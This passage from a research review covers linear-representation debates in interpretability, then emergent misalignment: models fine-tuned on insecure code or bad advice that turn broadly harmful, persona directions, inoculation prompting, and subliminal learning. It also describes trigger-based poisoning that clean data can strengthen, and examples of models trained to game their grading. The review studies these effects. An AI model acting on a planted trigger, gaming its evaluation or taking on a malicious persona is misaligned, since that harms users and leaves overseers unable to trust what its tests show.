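| A linear subspace for each position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| A linear subspace for each pair of neighboring symbols | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% |
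| Different magnitudes for different positions | 87% | 89% | 91% | 94% |

The same search found linear subspaces in equally small networks that were trained to repeat the sequence without receiving their own previous output as input. This suggests that the linear edits at 64 units did not fail because of a faulty search. An onion representation requires the feedback because the network outputs the symbol with the largest magnitude, receives it back as input and subtracts it before reading the next.

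The bottom row shows that the magnitude edit worked on the largest networks, even though these have separate linear subspaces for each position. A successful edit therefore doesn't identify the code a network uses. The case for onions in the small networks depends on the linear edits failing as well as the magnitude edit succeeding.

### When a redefinition sharpens a theory

Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis responded to the circles by changing its definition. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that an influential earlier statement of the hypothesis had mixed up two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. He kept only linear behavior, which requires that the representation of several features together is the sum of their separate representations, and that scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity but not its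 meaning. A circle can satisfy both conditions. Engels and colleagues, who originally called their paper "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear", accepted the distinction and agree that their circles lie in linear subspaces.

This defense becomes empty if the hypothesis allows subspaces of any size, because the hypothesis then rules out nothing. Every set of activations lies in some linear subspace, even if that subspace is the whole space. For example, the average activations for the seven days of the week always fit in six dimensions once we subtract their mean. Smith remarks that a vaguer definition of "feature" could protect the hypothesis from most counterexamples, and calls this a common move.

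Anthropic's definition avoids this because it still rules something out. Onion representations violate it because shrinking the vector for a first-position A by a factor of ten produces an A in second position rather than a fainter A. Anthropic also dropped a claim that had failed and stated which kind of result would send researchers "back to the drawing board". A redefinition makes a theory more precise if it specifies new observations that would refute it, but leaves the theory with less content if it only accommodates the old counterexample.

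The same note also suggested testing whether a model represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be some evidence for a continuous feature rather than a handful of separate directions. Engels and colleagues had reported something similar. In their results, "very early" moved a day's activations toward the day before, and "very late" moved them toward the day after.

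Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this more thoroughly and found mostly negative results. Clock times shifted the weekdays in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3°, while neighboring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" shifted them about as much. They then gave Llama sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activations on "Wednesday" halfway to a neighboring day. This changed the predicted time by about a minute. They also moved the activations the same distance along the difference between "late" and "early", a direction outside the weekday plane, and the predicted time changed by one to two hours. Time of day apparently has its own direction, almost at right angles to the circle.

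Uncertainty about the day also did not produce activations in the gaps between days. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed near the line from the center to one of the two days and moved inward as the odds became more even. This fits the idea that an activation's length encodes intensity. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activations steadily around the circle at an early layer, later layers changed little near each day and quickly in between. Earlier researchers found smooth changes, but they intervened close to the output, where few layers remained to turn a gradual change into a step.

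The weekdays therefore look more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than like one continuous quantity. This weakens the reason for treating them as a single feature, but it doesn't restore the one-dimensional hypothesis, because the circle still takes up two dimensions. Weekdays are naturally discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as color for later work.

The other common reply is that small recurrent networks are outside the hypothesis's scope. Csordás and colleagues need only one network to disprove the strong form as a claim about all neural networks, but their result doesn't refute it for large transformers. They partly concede this, noting that onions appeared only in small networks and suit only sequences read out in a fixed order. They suspect that large language models face similar pressure, because these also have to represent far more concepts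 than they have dimensions. But *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a network can store and read linearly may grow exponentially with its number of units, so having more concepts than dimensions doesn't by itself force a network to use magnitudes.

A defender who wants to exclude toy networks should define what makes a network a toy. The repeat task needs about 270 combinations of symbol and position, and the magnitude code was the only one that worked in networks with 64 units or fewer. If the defender stated the limit as a ratio of combinations to units, someone could build a large transformer just inside that limit and search it for concepts that are not directions.

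*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong form of the hypothesis almost certainly false for transformers too, but finds linear approximations useful for many concepts over a limited range. Smith has since written that the essay's title should have said the hypothesis "is wrong".

### Maps that can match anything

If some codes are nonlinear, researchers can search for them with nonlinear tools. These searches usually start from a proposed algorithm. For example, one task is to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. To test whether a network implements the algorithm, researchers take these steps.

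1. Transform the network's activations with an invertible map, and assign some of the resulting coordinates to the variable.
2. Run the network on two sentences, and copy those coordinates from one run into the other.
3. Undo the map, let the network finish, and compare its answer with what the algorithm gives after the same swap.

Researchers train the map to make the answers agree, and report how often the answers match on test sentences. Most allow only linear maps, usually rotations.

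*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction the test rules out almost nothing. Under a few mild conditions, a perfect map exists for any algorithm and any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each layer and each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations produces that answer. The activations then identify the whole input, so a flexible enough map can run the algorithm itself and choose activations that make the network give the right answer.

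In the Othello example, the map from (s, t) to (s × t, t) is invertible, and it makes "black" the first coordinate. A search that allows such maps cannot distinguish a network that tracks "black" from one that tracks "mine".

Results with learned maps largely agreed with the theorem. On the sentence task, nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, and also matched it to small trained models that can't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model, and the match improved roughly as the model did during training. On another task, some variables seemed to become hard to find in the third layer of a small network when linear maps were used, but this pattern disappeared with nonlinear maps.

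Linear maps seem to measure something about the network, but a researcher who allows only linear maps has assumed the hypothesis being tested. Sutter and colleagues admit that they favor linear maps by intuition and can't give an argument for them. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network did, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves.

In one of their extra experiments, the nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A proof that some perfect map exists gives no reason to expect that a map learned from limited data will work on new cases. An experimenter can therefore partly remedy the problem by fixing the map's size beforehand, training one map on the trained network and another on a random network, and testing both on new names. If the map worked for the trained network but not for the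 random one, that would be much better evidence of a nonlinear code than a perfect score on familiar names.

### Directions that bend and drift

Even where a linear probe works, the best direction for it may change. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues studied how language models represent a probability distribution with mean μ and spread σ. The activations lay along curves, and the best direction for a probe turned as μ changed. They also tried to predict the activations for new combinations of μ and σ by combining the curve for μ alone with the curve for σ alone, but the predictions were inaccurate. This is evidence against the condition that features combine by addition, although μ and σ might still combine that way in other coordinates. *Representations in Motion* (2026) examines a related change, following a concept's directions from one layer to the next.

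Context can even change which side of a direction a statement falls on. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found directions that separate factual from nonfactual statements and tracked them over the course of conversations. Some statements that the model first represented as factual moved to the nonfactual side, and vice versa, across many layers.

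After such a flip, the direction may no longer represent "factual", or it may still do so while the model represents different statements as true, perhaps only within the conversation. The study helps to distinguish these explanations because statements unrelated to the conversation generally kept their positions along the direction, so it had not simply reversed. But testing a probe only on isolated statements would not have revealed the change. Anyone who uses a direction found before fine-tuning on the fine-tuned model, including a proposed single direction for misalignment, needs the same kind of comparison, with statements that the new training should not have affected.

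## Fine-tuning datasets that differ in one respect

The idea of a single direction for misalignment grew out of a surprising fine-tuning result. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without mentioning them. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for the eradication of humanity. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on data with a narrow flaw.

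The dataset had 6,000 examples, each an ordinary request for code followed by a flawed completion. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports original misalignment rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions the researchers fixed in advance.

Experimenters have more control when they change the data than when they intervene on a network, because they can copy a dataset, change one thing in every example, and train a copy of the same model on each version.

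### The same code with an innocent request

Betley and colleagues' most informative control, the educational dataset, keeps the assistant's code and changes only the user's message, which now asks for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), neither this dataset nor one with secure code produced the broad effect.

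The two controls rule out several explanations. If any fine-tuning degraded a model's good behavior, both should have caused misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) makes the same point about later datasets, whose benign versions do not cause comparable harm. The educational control also rules out any theory in which the effect depends only on the text the model learns to produce. A referee for *Nature*, which published a later version of the work, suggested that words like "exploit", "kill" and "payload" might be responsible. In the published *Peer Review File*, Betley and colleagues reply that "exploit" and "kill" never occur in the dataset and "payload" occurs five times in 6,000 examples. The educational dataset also contains the same code, so if the vocabulary were responsible, that dataset should have caused misalignment too.

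Separate experiments tested two further explanations. One is that the fine-tuning merely removed the model's refusals, but models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests behaved very differently from the insecure-code models, which give harmful answers to harmless questions. The other is that safety training somehow makes the effect possible, but the effect also appears in base models, which have had no training as assistants. In one comparison, 58% of a base model's answers were misaligned when the training format had labeled the author of the insecure code an assistant, and 6% when it had labeled both speakers as users.

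The educational control does not show why the request matters. The same referee proposed that the innocent requests act as strong contextual cues that override the broader lesson, and that the model does not infer anything about deception. Betley and colleagues answered by citing later work on other datasets and on the internals of misaligned models. That work makes their interpretation more plausible, but it is not a control that separates the two interpretations.

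The contrast was also absent in a smaller model. Nadaf fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both datasets and collected 400 answers from each trained model. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. At the first training step, the insecure dataset raised the probability of misaligned answers more than the educational one did in 69% of groups of test questions, as expected, but the difference was only about 7% as large as the effect the two datasets had in common. The educational control is therefore strong evidence about GPT-4o but much weaker evidence about language models in general.

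### What the judge counts

Most studies have kept the original scoring method, in which another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the resulting misalignment rates depend heavily on the few questions asked, the choice of judge model and the thresholds.

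The usual method can also overcount. A model trained on bad medical advice that gives more bad medical advice has only learned its task, and a dangerous answer may come from a model that fine-tuning has made less competent. Sometimes the method leaves few answers to count. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code. The model then answered most questions with code, and the judge could score only 18 of its 240 answers.

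Domingues and colleagues built a stricter benchmark. Its 3,202 test items cover eight behaviors, including deception and discrimination. It excludes items from the training domain and measures capability separately. They applied it to eight models and 13 datasets. Twelve of the datasets had a control with the same prompts but well-behaved answers, and misalignment in these controls was close to zero. The phenomenon therefore still appears under better measurement, but comparisons of rates between studies are of little use. Models with nearly the same overall rate could also misbehave in very different ways, and a theory that predicts only a rate would miss these differences.

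### Five explanations and what they predict

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model adopts a persona, a consistent pattern of behavior across tasks that can be described briefly. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its pretraining text. Some of these characters are more likely than others to give harmful answers, so fine-tuning on such answers can reduce the loss by strengthening a malicious character, which also strengthens that character's other habits. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a similar account. They extracted "persona vectors" by comparing a model's activations under instructions to be evil and to be kind, and found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models along these vectors.

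In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues proposed a second account, that models trained on different harmful datasets all move along nearly the same direction in activation space. They proposed a third in 2026, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, arguing that training favors general misalignment because it is a more stable and efficient way to fit the data than misbehaving in only one domain.

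Costa and Vicente suggested in May 2026 that fine-tuning also damages the mechanisms that keep personas separate. Li, Dai and colleagues argued in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (August 2026) that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, in which misbehavior spreads to prompts that the model represents as similar to its training data.

The table lists what each account implies for four tests. Some entries are inferences, because the proponents did not state a prediction.

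| Explanation | Same code, innocent request | Same content, different format | Directions from different datasets | Where misalignment appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted persona | Little effect, because the code no longer suggests a malicious author | Similar effect if the author still looks malicious | Similar | Wherever that character would misbehave |
| Shared direction | No prediction | Same direction | Nearly parallel | No prediction |
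| Easier broad solution | No prediction until someone measures both solutions | No prediction until someone measures both solutions | Similar | Across unrelated topics |
| Personas break down | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | In every role, with cruder and less stable answers |
| Similarity to training data | Depends on how close the new requests are to the test questions | Stronger in the format closer to the test questions | Different for dissimilar datasets | On questions close to the training data |

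Only the persona account clearly predicts the outcome of the educational control, though its proponents knew that outcome when they proposed it.

### Evidence for personas

Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, even under a stricter judge than Betley and colleagues used, but fine-tuning it on the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

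They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million directions to compare activations before and after fine-tuning. From the directions whose activity had risen, they took the 1,000 of most interest, steered the model along each, and kept the ten that most strongly influenced misalignment. The strongest direction responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so they call it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

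Steering a model along most directions would not produce misaligned answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this by steering each of three open models along 50 directions, drawn at random from those whose activity had changed most. On average, the highest rate of coherent misaligned answers was 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2–4.6% for directions they had chosen by meaning. One direction in a fourth model reached 62%, while fine-tuning itself had reached at most 35%.

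These experiments show that some persona-like directions can cause misalignment, but not that a single persona accounts for it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, steering with the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm direction did produce factual errors. Models trained on different datasets misbehaved in different ways, and no model's behavior matched the pattern produced by any one direction. If proponents can choose a new mixture of personas for each model after seeing how it behaves, the theory rules out very little.

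Costa and Vicente asked models to answer a moral questionnaire, on a scale from 0 to 5, while playing each of 100 characters. GPT-4o chose an endpoint of the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Fine-tuned models also answered less consistently when asked the same question repeatedly in the same role. Across four model families, the measure of consistency fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the drop is not specific to harmful data.

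To tell whether a model had lost the distinctions between its personas or had switched to a darker character, Costa and Vicente counted how many directions the differences between personas effectively occupy. If fine-tuning moved every persona the same distance toward a dark character, this number would stay the same. In the final layer of one model, it fell by 10.5% after fine-tuning on insecure code, about seven percentage points more than after fine-tuning on secure code. The test is sensible, but Costa and Vicente had only one training run per condition and did not intervene on the supposed cause. They also acknowledge that a model may both lose distinctions between personas and adopt a darker one.

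### Why not just learn the narrow task?

Soligo and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming generally misaligned. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not prevent general misalignment, but penalizing changes to the model's answers in other domains did. A narrow solution therefore exists, which leaves open why ordinary training does not find it.

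They found that the general solution reached a lower training loss than the other for the same size of weight change, was less sensitive to small disturbances, and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. The first measure resembles efficiency in Varma and colleagues' theory of grokking, but Varma and colleagues used their theory to predict ungrokking before observing it. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether their measurements can predict anything and that they did no pretraining experiments. The unwanted spread may also be hard to remove completely. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* cites a comparison of several training methods, none of which fully kept the narrow behavior while preventing the broad one.

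### The same content as code or as advice

Li and colleagues measured how far each test prompt lies from the fine-tuning data before any fine-tuning happens. They ran the original model on both sets of prompts, averaged the activations for the training prompts, and defined

distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the test prompt's activations and that average

They then fine-tuned the model and had a judge score the harmfulness of its answers to 822 prompts, chosen because a malicious assistant could plausibly answer them harmfully. The answers were less harmful for prompts farther from the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance increased. For the same models before fine-tuning, the average was −0.07.

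This correlation would be weaker for individual prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, put them into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between prompts at similar distances. They also report each model's correlation at the layer where it was strongest, although the pattern held across many layers. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, open-ended questions tended to be closer to the training data, so the correlation there may partly reflect how much freedom a prompt gives the model.

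The distance also can't predict whether fine-tuning will cause misalignment, because the main analysis computes it from the prompts alone. Wang and colleagues' correct and incorrect datasets share their prompts, so each test question is equally far from both, yet only the incorrect answers cause misalignment. At most, distance predicts where misalignment will appear if it occurs.

Li and colleagues' format test comes closer to changing only one thing. They rewrote bad medical advice and a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences as programming tasks, and rewrote insecure code as advice. For example, one answer about music became the return value of a function called "preferred_music_style". Changing the format alone reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The advice versions, which look more like the test questions, had the stronger effect.

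Similarity explains this result well, but the persona account can explain it too. In the example that Li and colleagues print, the advice version of an insecure snippet includes a sentence, absent from the code version, telling the user that a safer pattern would be "unnecessary fussiness". The rewrite therefore also changed how much the answer reveals about its author, and the persona account predicts a stronger effect from an author who argues against caution. A better test would include the same statements of attitude in both versions.

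Vetter and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the persona directions, and found many stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. This counts against the idea that harmful subject matter is enough to cause misalignment. But the pairs differ from the documents in both structure and authorship, and the researchers leave open which difference matters.

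### Do the directions match?

Soligo and colleagues reported that the misalignment directions from different models had cosine similarities above 0.8, and that removing one of them could realign models trained on other datasets. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with datasets in different formats. The table gives averages over layers.

| Model | Datasets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
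| Olmo | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

The values near zero refute the claim that all emergently misaligned models share one direction. They are consistent with the weaker claim that models trained on advice or chat share one. The intermediate value, 0.46, is far above the cosine similarity of around 0.01 that is typical of two random directions in a space with about 5,000 dimensions, so a change of format weakens the resemblance but leaves much of it.

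Li and colleagues also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Before this, 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, while removing a direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. If the second direction represented misalignment in general, removing it should have lowered the rate. The increase is harder to interpret, since removing an unrelated direction should have had very little effect. The results table doesn't include a random direction for comparison, so we can't tell whether the increase has anything to do with insecure code.

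Li and colleagues also made models malicious through instructions instead of training. Averaged over four models, the correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 under an evil instruction. They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch on a general evil persona. But the correlations varied a lot between models. In Olmo the two were almost the same, −0.65 and −0.66, and in another model the correlation under the evil instruction was +0.69.

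### Removing a persona before it forms

Nadaf's experiments from July 2026 are the strongest support for the persona account, because they intervene during training on something Nadaf had already identified. Nadaf gave the unmodified Qwen model the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as cautious. Any difference in the activations therefore came from the description of the speaker. The main directions of difference were similar in four unrelated domains, including code.

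| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the persona directions removed from the activations | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with the same number of random directions removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

Adding a random vector of the same length to the original model produced no misalignment. These results are hard to explain if the effect is unrelated to how the model represents speakers.

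Nadaf reports a serious confound in the removal experiment, however. The model also failed to learn the narrow task, and a score for how well it had picked up the bad advice fell from 0.902 to zero. The intervention may therefore have prevented the model from learning any harmful behavior that could spread. A proponent of personas can answer that a reckless adviser is already a persona, but then the experiment doesn't explain why the harm spreads beyond advice. The random directions may also have been an easy comparison, since Nadaf did not check that they carried as much of the model's activity as the persona directions did.

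Removing the persona directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about 36% of the misaligned answers. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the persona direction during training, instead of removing the direction, raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Because results depend on when and how the intervention is done, an ablation that backfires, like the one in Olmo, is weak evidence against personas.

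Nadaf also found that three published misaligned models had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. All three were trained on advice about medicine, finance or sports, the datasets that Li and colleagues expect to give similar results. The two sets of results conflict less than the titles suggest, because a model could acquire a harmful persona and express it mainly in contexts that resemble its training data.

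### Inoculation prompting

If the implied motive matters, giving a reason for the bad behavior during training should limit its spread. Two teams, led by Tan and by Wichers, published this idea in 2025 as inoculation prompting. They put an instruction that openly asks for the unwanted behavior before the training examples, and leave it out when people use the model. The instruction can then account for the behavior, much as the request in the educational dataset accounts for the insecure code.

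Nadaf compared the first training step under such an instruction with the first step under a scrambled version of the same length. The real instruction clearly reduced the push toward broad misalignment, and the scrambled one had only about a tenth of the effect, so extra text alone does not explain the reduction. Nadaf did not continue training to see whether the difference lasted.

The method works less well if the model has learned to misbehave whenever it sees something like the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues reported in 2026 that inoculated models can behave well on ordinary prompts and badly on prompts that resemble their training context. This gives some support to the *Nature* referee's view that contextual cues explain the result of the educational control. It also means a test on ordinary questions can't show whether the model never formed a harmful tendency or tied one to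 a cue.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues found an effect called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, generates data with no apparent connection to the trait, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on this data picks up the trait. No explanation based on the content of the data can account for the effect, which requires that teacher and student start from the same weights.

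A theorem explains why the starting weights matter. Let both models start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher take a small gradient step εd that strengthens the trait. For any input x, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then change by about εJd. If the student takes one small gradient step to match them under squared error, its weights move by a positive multiple of εJᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's is proportional to

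d · JᵀJd = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

To a first approximation, the student therefore can't move away from the trait, whatever the inputs are about, and it moves toward the trait unless Jd is zero.

A model with two weights shows what goes wrong when the teacher and student start from different weights. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the trait is a high output on the input (1, 1). The teacher moves from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.1), which raises that output from 0 to 0.2. A student that also starts at (0, 0) and learns to match the teacher on the input (1, 0) alone ends at (0.1, 0), so its output on (1, 1) rises to 0.1. A student that starts at (0.5, 0) ends at the same weights, but its output on (1, 1) falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Training this student mostly corrects its initial difference from the teacher, which is unrelated to the trait.

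The theorem covers one small step and gives only the direction of the change, so it doesn't predict how strong the trait will become after thousands of steps. It also assumes plain gradient descent. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that a student picked up a trait from number lists when trained with the common optimizer AdamW, but never with plain stochastic gradient descent. The paper cites another study with the same finding. Shared starting weights may be necessary, but the theorem leaves out something important about why the effect is large enough to notice.

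Subliminal learning may also confound some of the earlier experiments. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the incorrect answers and then fine-tuned GPT-4o on them, so the model could have picked up a trait from the way the answers were written, independently of the errors. Two other results make this an unlikely explanation for emergent misalignment as a whole. Soligo and colleagues also generated their data with GPT-4o, but the misalignment appeared in models from other developers. Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment in a reasoning model using reinforcement learning, which supplied a score for each answer but no text to imitate.

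### Clean data that strengthens the effect

Harmful data often has less effect when it is mixed with harmless data, as one would expect. With the dataset size fixed at 6,000, Wang and colleagues found that misalignment appeared once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. Clarke and colleagues reported the opposite in November 2026.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German, and a student trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. With this addition, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

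Clarke and colleagues tested alternative explanations. Training on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps as the largest mixture produced no German, and training on 20 times as many of Michael's lists produced German at most 4% of the time. Removing the names from every example eliminated the effect in all nine settings they tried. With 30,000 lists in total, the rate of German was zero when all or none were Michael's and peaked at 58.7% when 30% were.

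The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another experiment, the examples for Michael used obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, which can lead a model to adopt a 19th-century persona. Adding examples with current bird names for other users raised the rate of 19th-century answers to Michael from 8.1% to 71.9%. A small image classifier showed the same effect. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on digits from 0 to 4 and labeled them 7. The classifier labeled only 9.8% of other digits with a patch as 7, but adding correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised the rate to 60.5%. Adding the same number of other correctly labeled digits instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the additional data had to provide the right contrast.

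They explain this with a regression that has two features, the task and the trigger (here, the name). In the poisoned examples the two always occur together, so the data can't show which of them goes with the trait. Regularization favors the task, because it is the larger feature and needs a smaller coefficient. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves only the trigger to explain it. On an ordinary question that mentions the trigger, the student shows a fraction of the trait equal to

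L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)]

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q is the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, and a and c are the strengths of the penalties on the task and the trigger. With the values that Clarke and colleagues use for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean ones raises it to 0.76.

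The formula's agreement with the measured 72% is not a test, because the constants were chosen for illustration. Largely regardless of the constants, the formula also predicts that for a fixed total number of examples and q = 1, L should peak when about half of them are poisoned. The measured peak was at 30%, but its position varied between repetitions and the predicted curve is almost flat in that region. The formula fails more clearly when there is no clean data. It predicts almost no effect however many poisoned examples there are, but another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples alone.

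Clarke and colleagues also applied the test to inoculation prompting. In their poisoned examples, an instruction asked an assistant to game the grading of its work, and the assistant did so. After training on these alone, 6.7% of the model's answers under the instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When 80% of the examples were honest answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt, the rate under the instruction rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt was 4.5%. Replacing the honest answers with general instruction data gave a rate of 9.7% under the instruction, and mathematics problems gave 6.0%. The instruction meant to contain the behavior had become a trigger for it, although the differences are much smaller than in the German experiment and come from three runs per setting, each measured at its worst point.

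Wang and colleagues' mixtures are consistent with this. Their prompts didn't indicate which answers would be bad, so the correct examples could not teach the model to associate the harm with a cue.

The result refutes any method that estimates the effect of each training example separately and adds up the effects. The student's original model generated the clean number lists, and the average gradient on a model's own unfiltered output is zero, so at the start of training these lists don't move the weights in any consistent direction. They matter only after the poisoned lists have begun to change the model. A theory can still account for this with a nearly linear model, as the regression does, if it follows training on the whole dataset instead of extrapolating from the first step.

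## Forecasts recorded before fine-tuning

Nearly all the explanations of emergent misalignment came after the result. A theorist with a plausible story for each of two outcomes can explain whichever one happens. Before the experiment, the same theorist would have to give each outcome a probability of 50%, and so admit that the theory doesn't help in this case. A recorded forecast also stops the theorist from choosing the test questions or the threshold after seeing the results. Betley and colleagues raised how to predict misalignment systematically as an open question when they first reported the effect.

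They had also surveyed experts before publishing. Soligo and colleagues say that the survey was pre-registered, meaning that its design was fixed in advance, and that the experts failed to predict the result. Turner, Soligo and colleagues write in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the answers showed the effect was highly unexpected.

Some researchers have since replied that they always expected training to generalize in strange ways. That expectation ruled out very little, because it would have fitted a model that developed an odd moral obsession as well as it fits emergent misalignment. Even a numerical forecast is ambiguous if it doesn't specify the test questions. GPT-4o's misalignment rate was 20% on one set of questions and 6% on another, so a prediction of 5% would have been badly wrong for the first set and nearly right for the second. A forecaster has to specify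 the model, the data, the test questions and the scoring rule, and then predict a number.

### A benchmark for forecasts

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench, a set of over 5,000 questions with known answers. Each question concerns one of 17 models, one of 32 fine-tuning datasets and one of 16 failure modes, such as sycophancy, deception or power-seeking. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure more common.

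Ten of the datasets each contain one kind of bad behavior in one domain, such as finance answers that hide uncertainty. Six contain ordinary questions with correct answers. The other 16 come from two public collections of training data, and most of them have bad examples mixed in at rates of 10% to 50%.

To find the true outcome, Chen and colleagues asked each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, repeating each question 20 times, both before and after fine-tuning. Exactly one option in each question is misaligned. The outcome is "yes" only if the increase in how often the model chooses that option is statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift after fine-tuning on harmless data (the null control).

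The test set pairs the five strongest models with nine datasets, and Chen and colleagues used neither these models nor these datasets to fit their forecaster. The answer is "yes" for 95 of the 426 questions, or about 22%. Someone who always answered "no" would be right 78% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure here, and Chen and colleagues mainly use two others.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

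Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 adds 0.04 if the answer is "yes" and 0.64 if it is "no". A constant forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25, and a constant forecast of 0.22 scores about 0.17 on this test set.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well forecasts rank the questions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" question, with ties counting as half. A forecaster who gives every question the same probability therefore gets 0.5. The test set has 95 × 331 = 31,445 pairs of one "yes" and one "no" question, so a forecaster with an AUROC of 0.8 and no ties puts about 6,300 of them in the wrong order.

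| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Constant forecast of 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Past frequency of each failure mode | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Open model fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four useful signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 |

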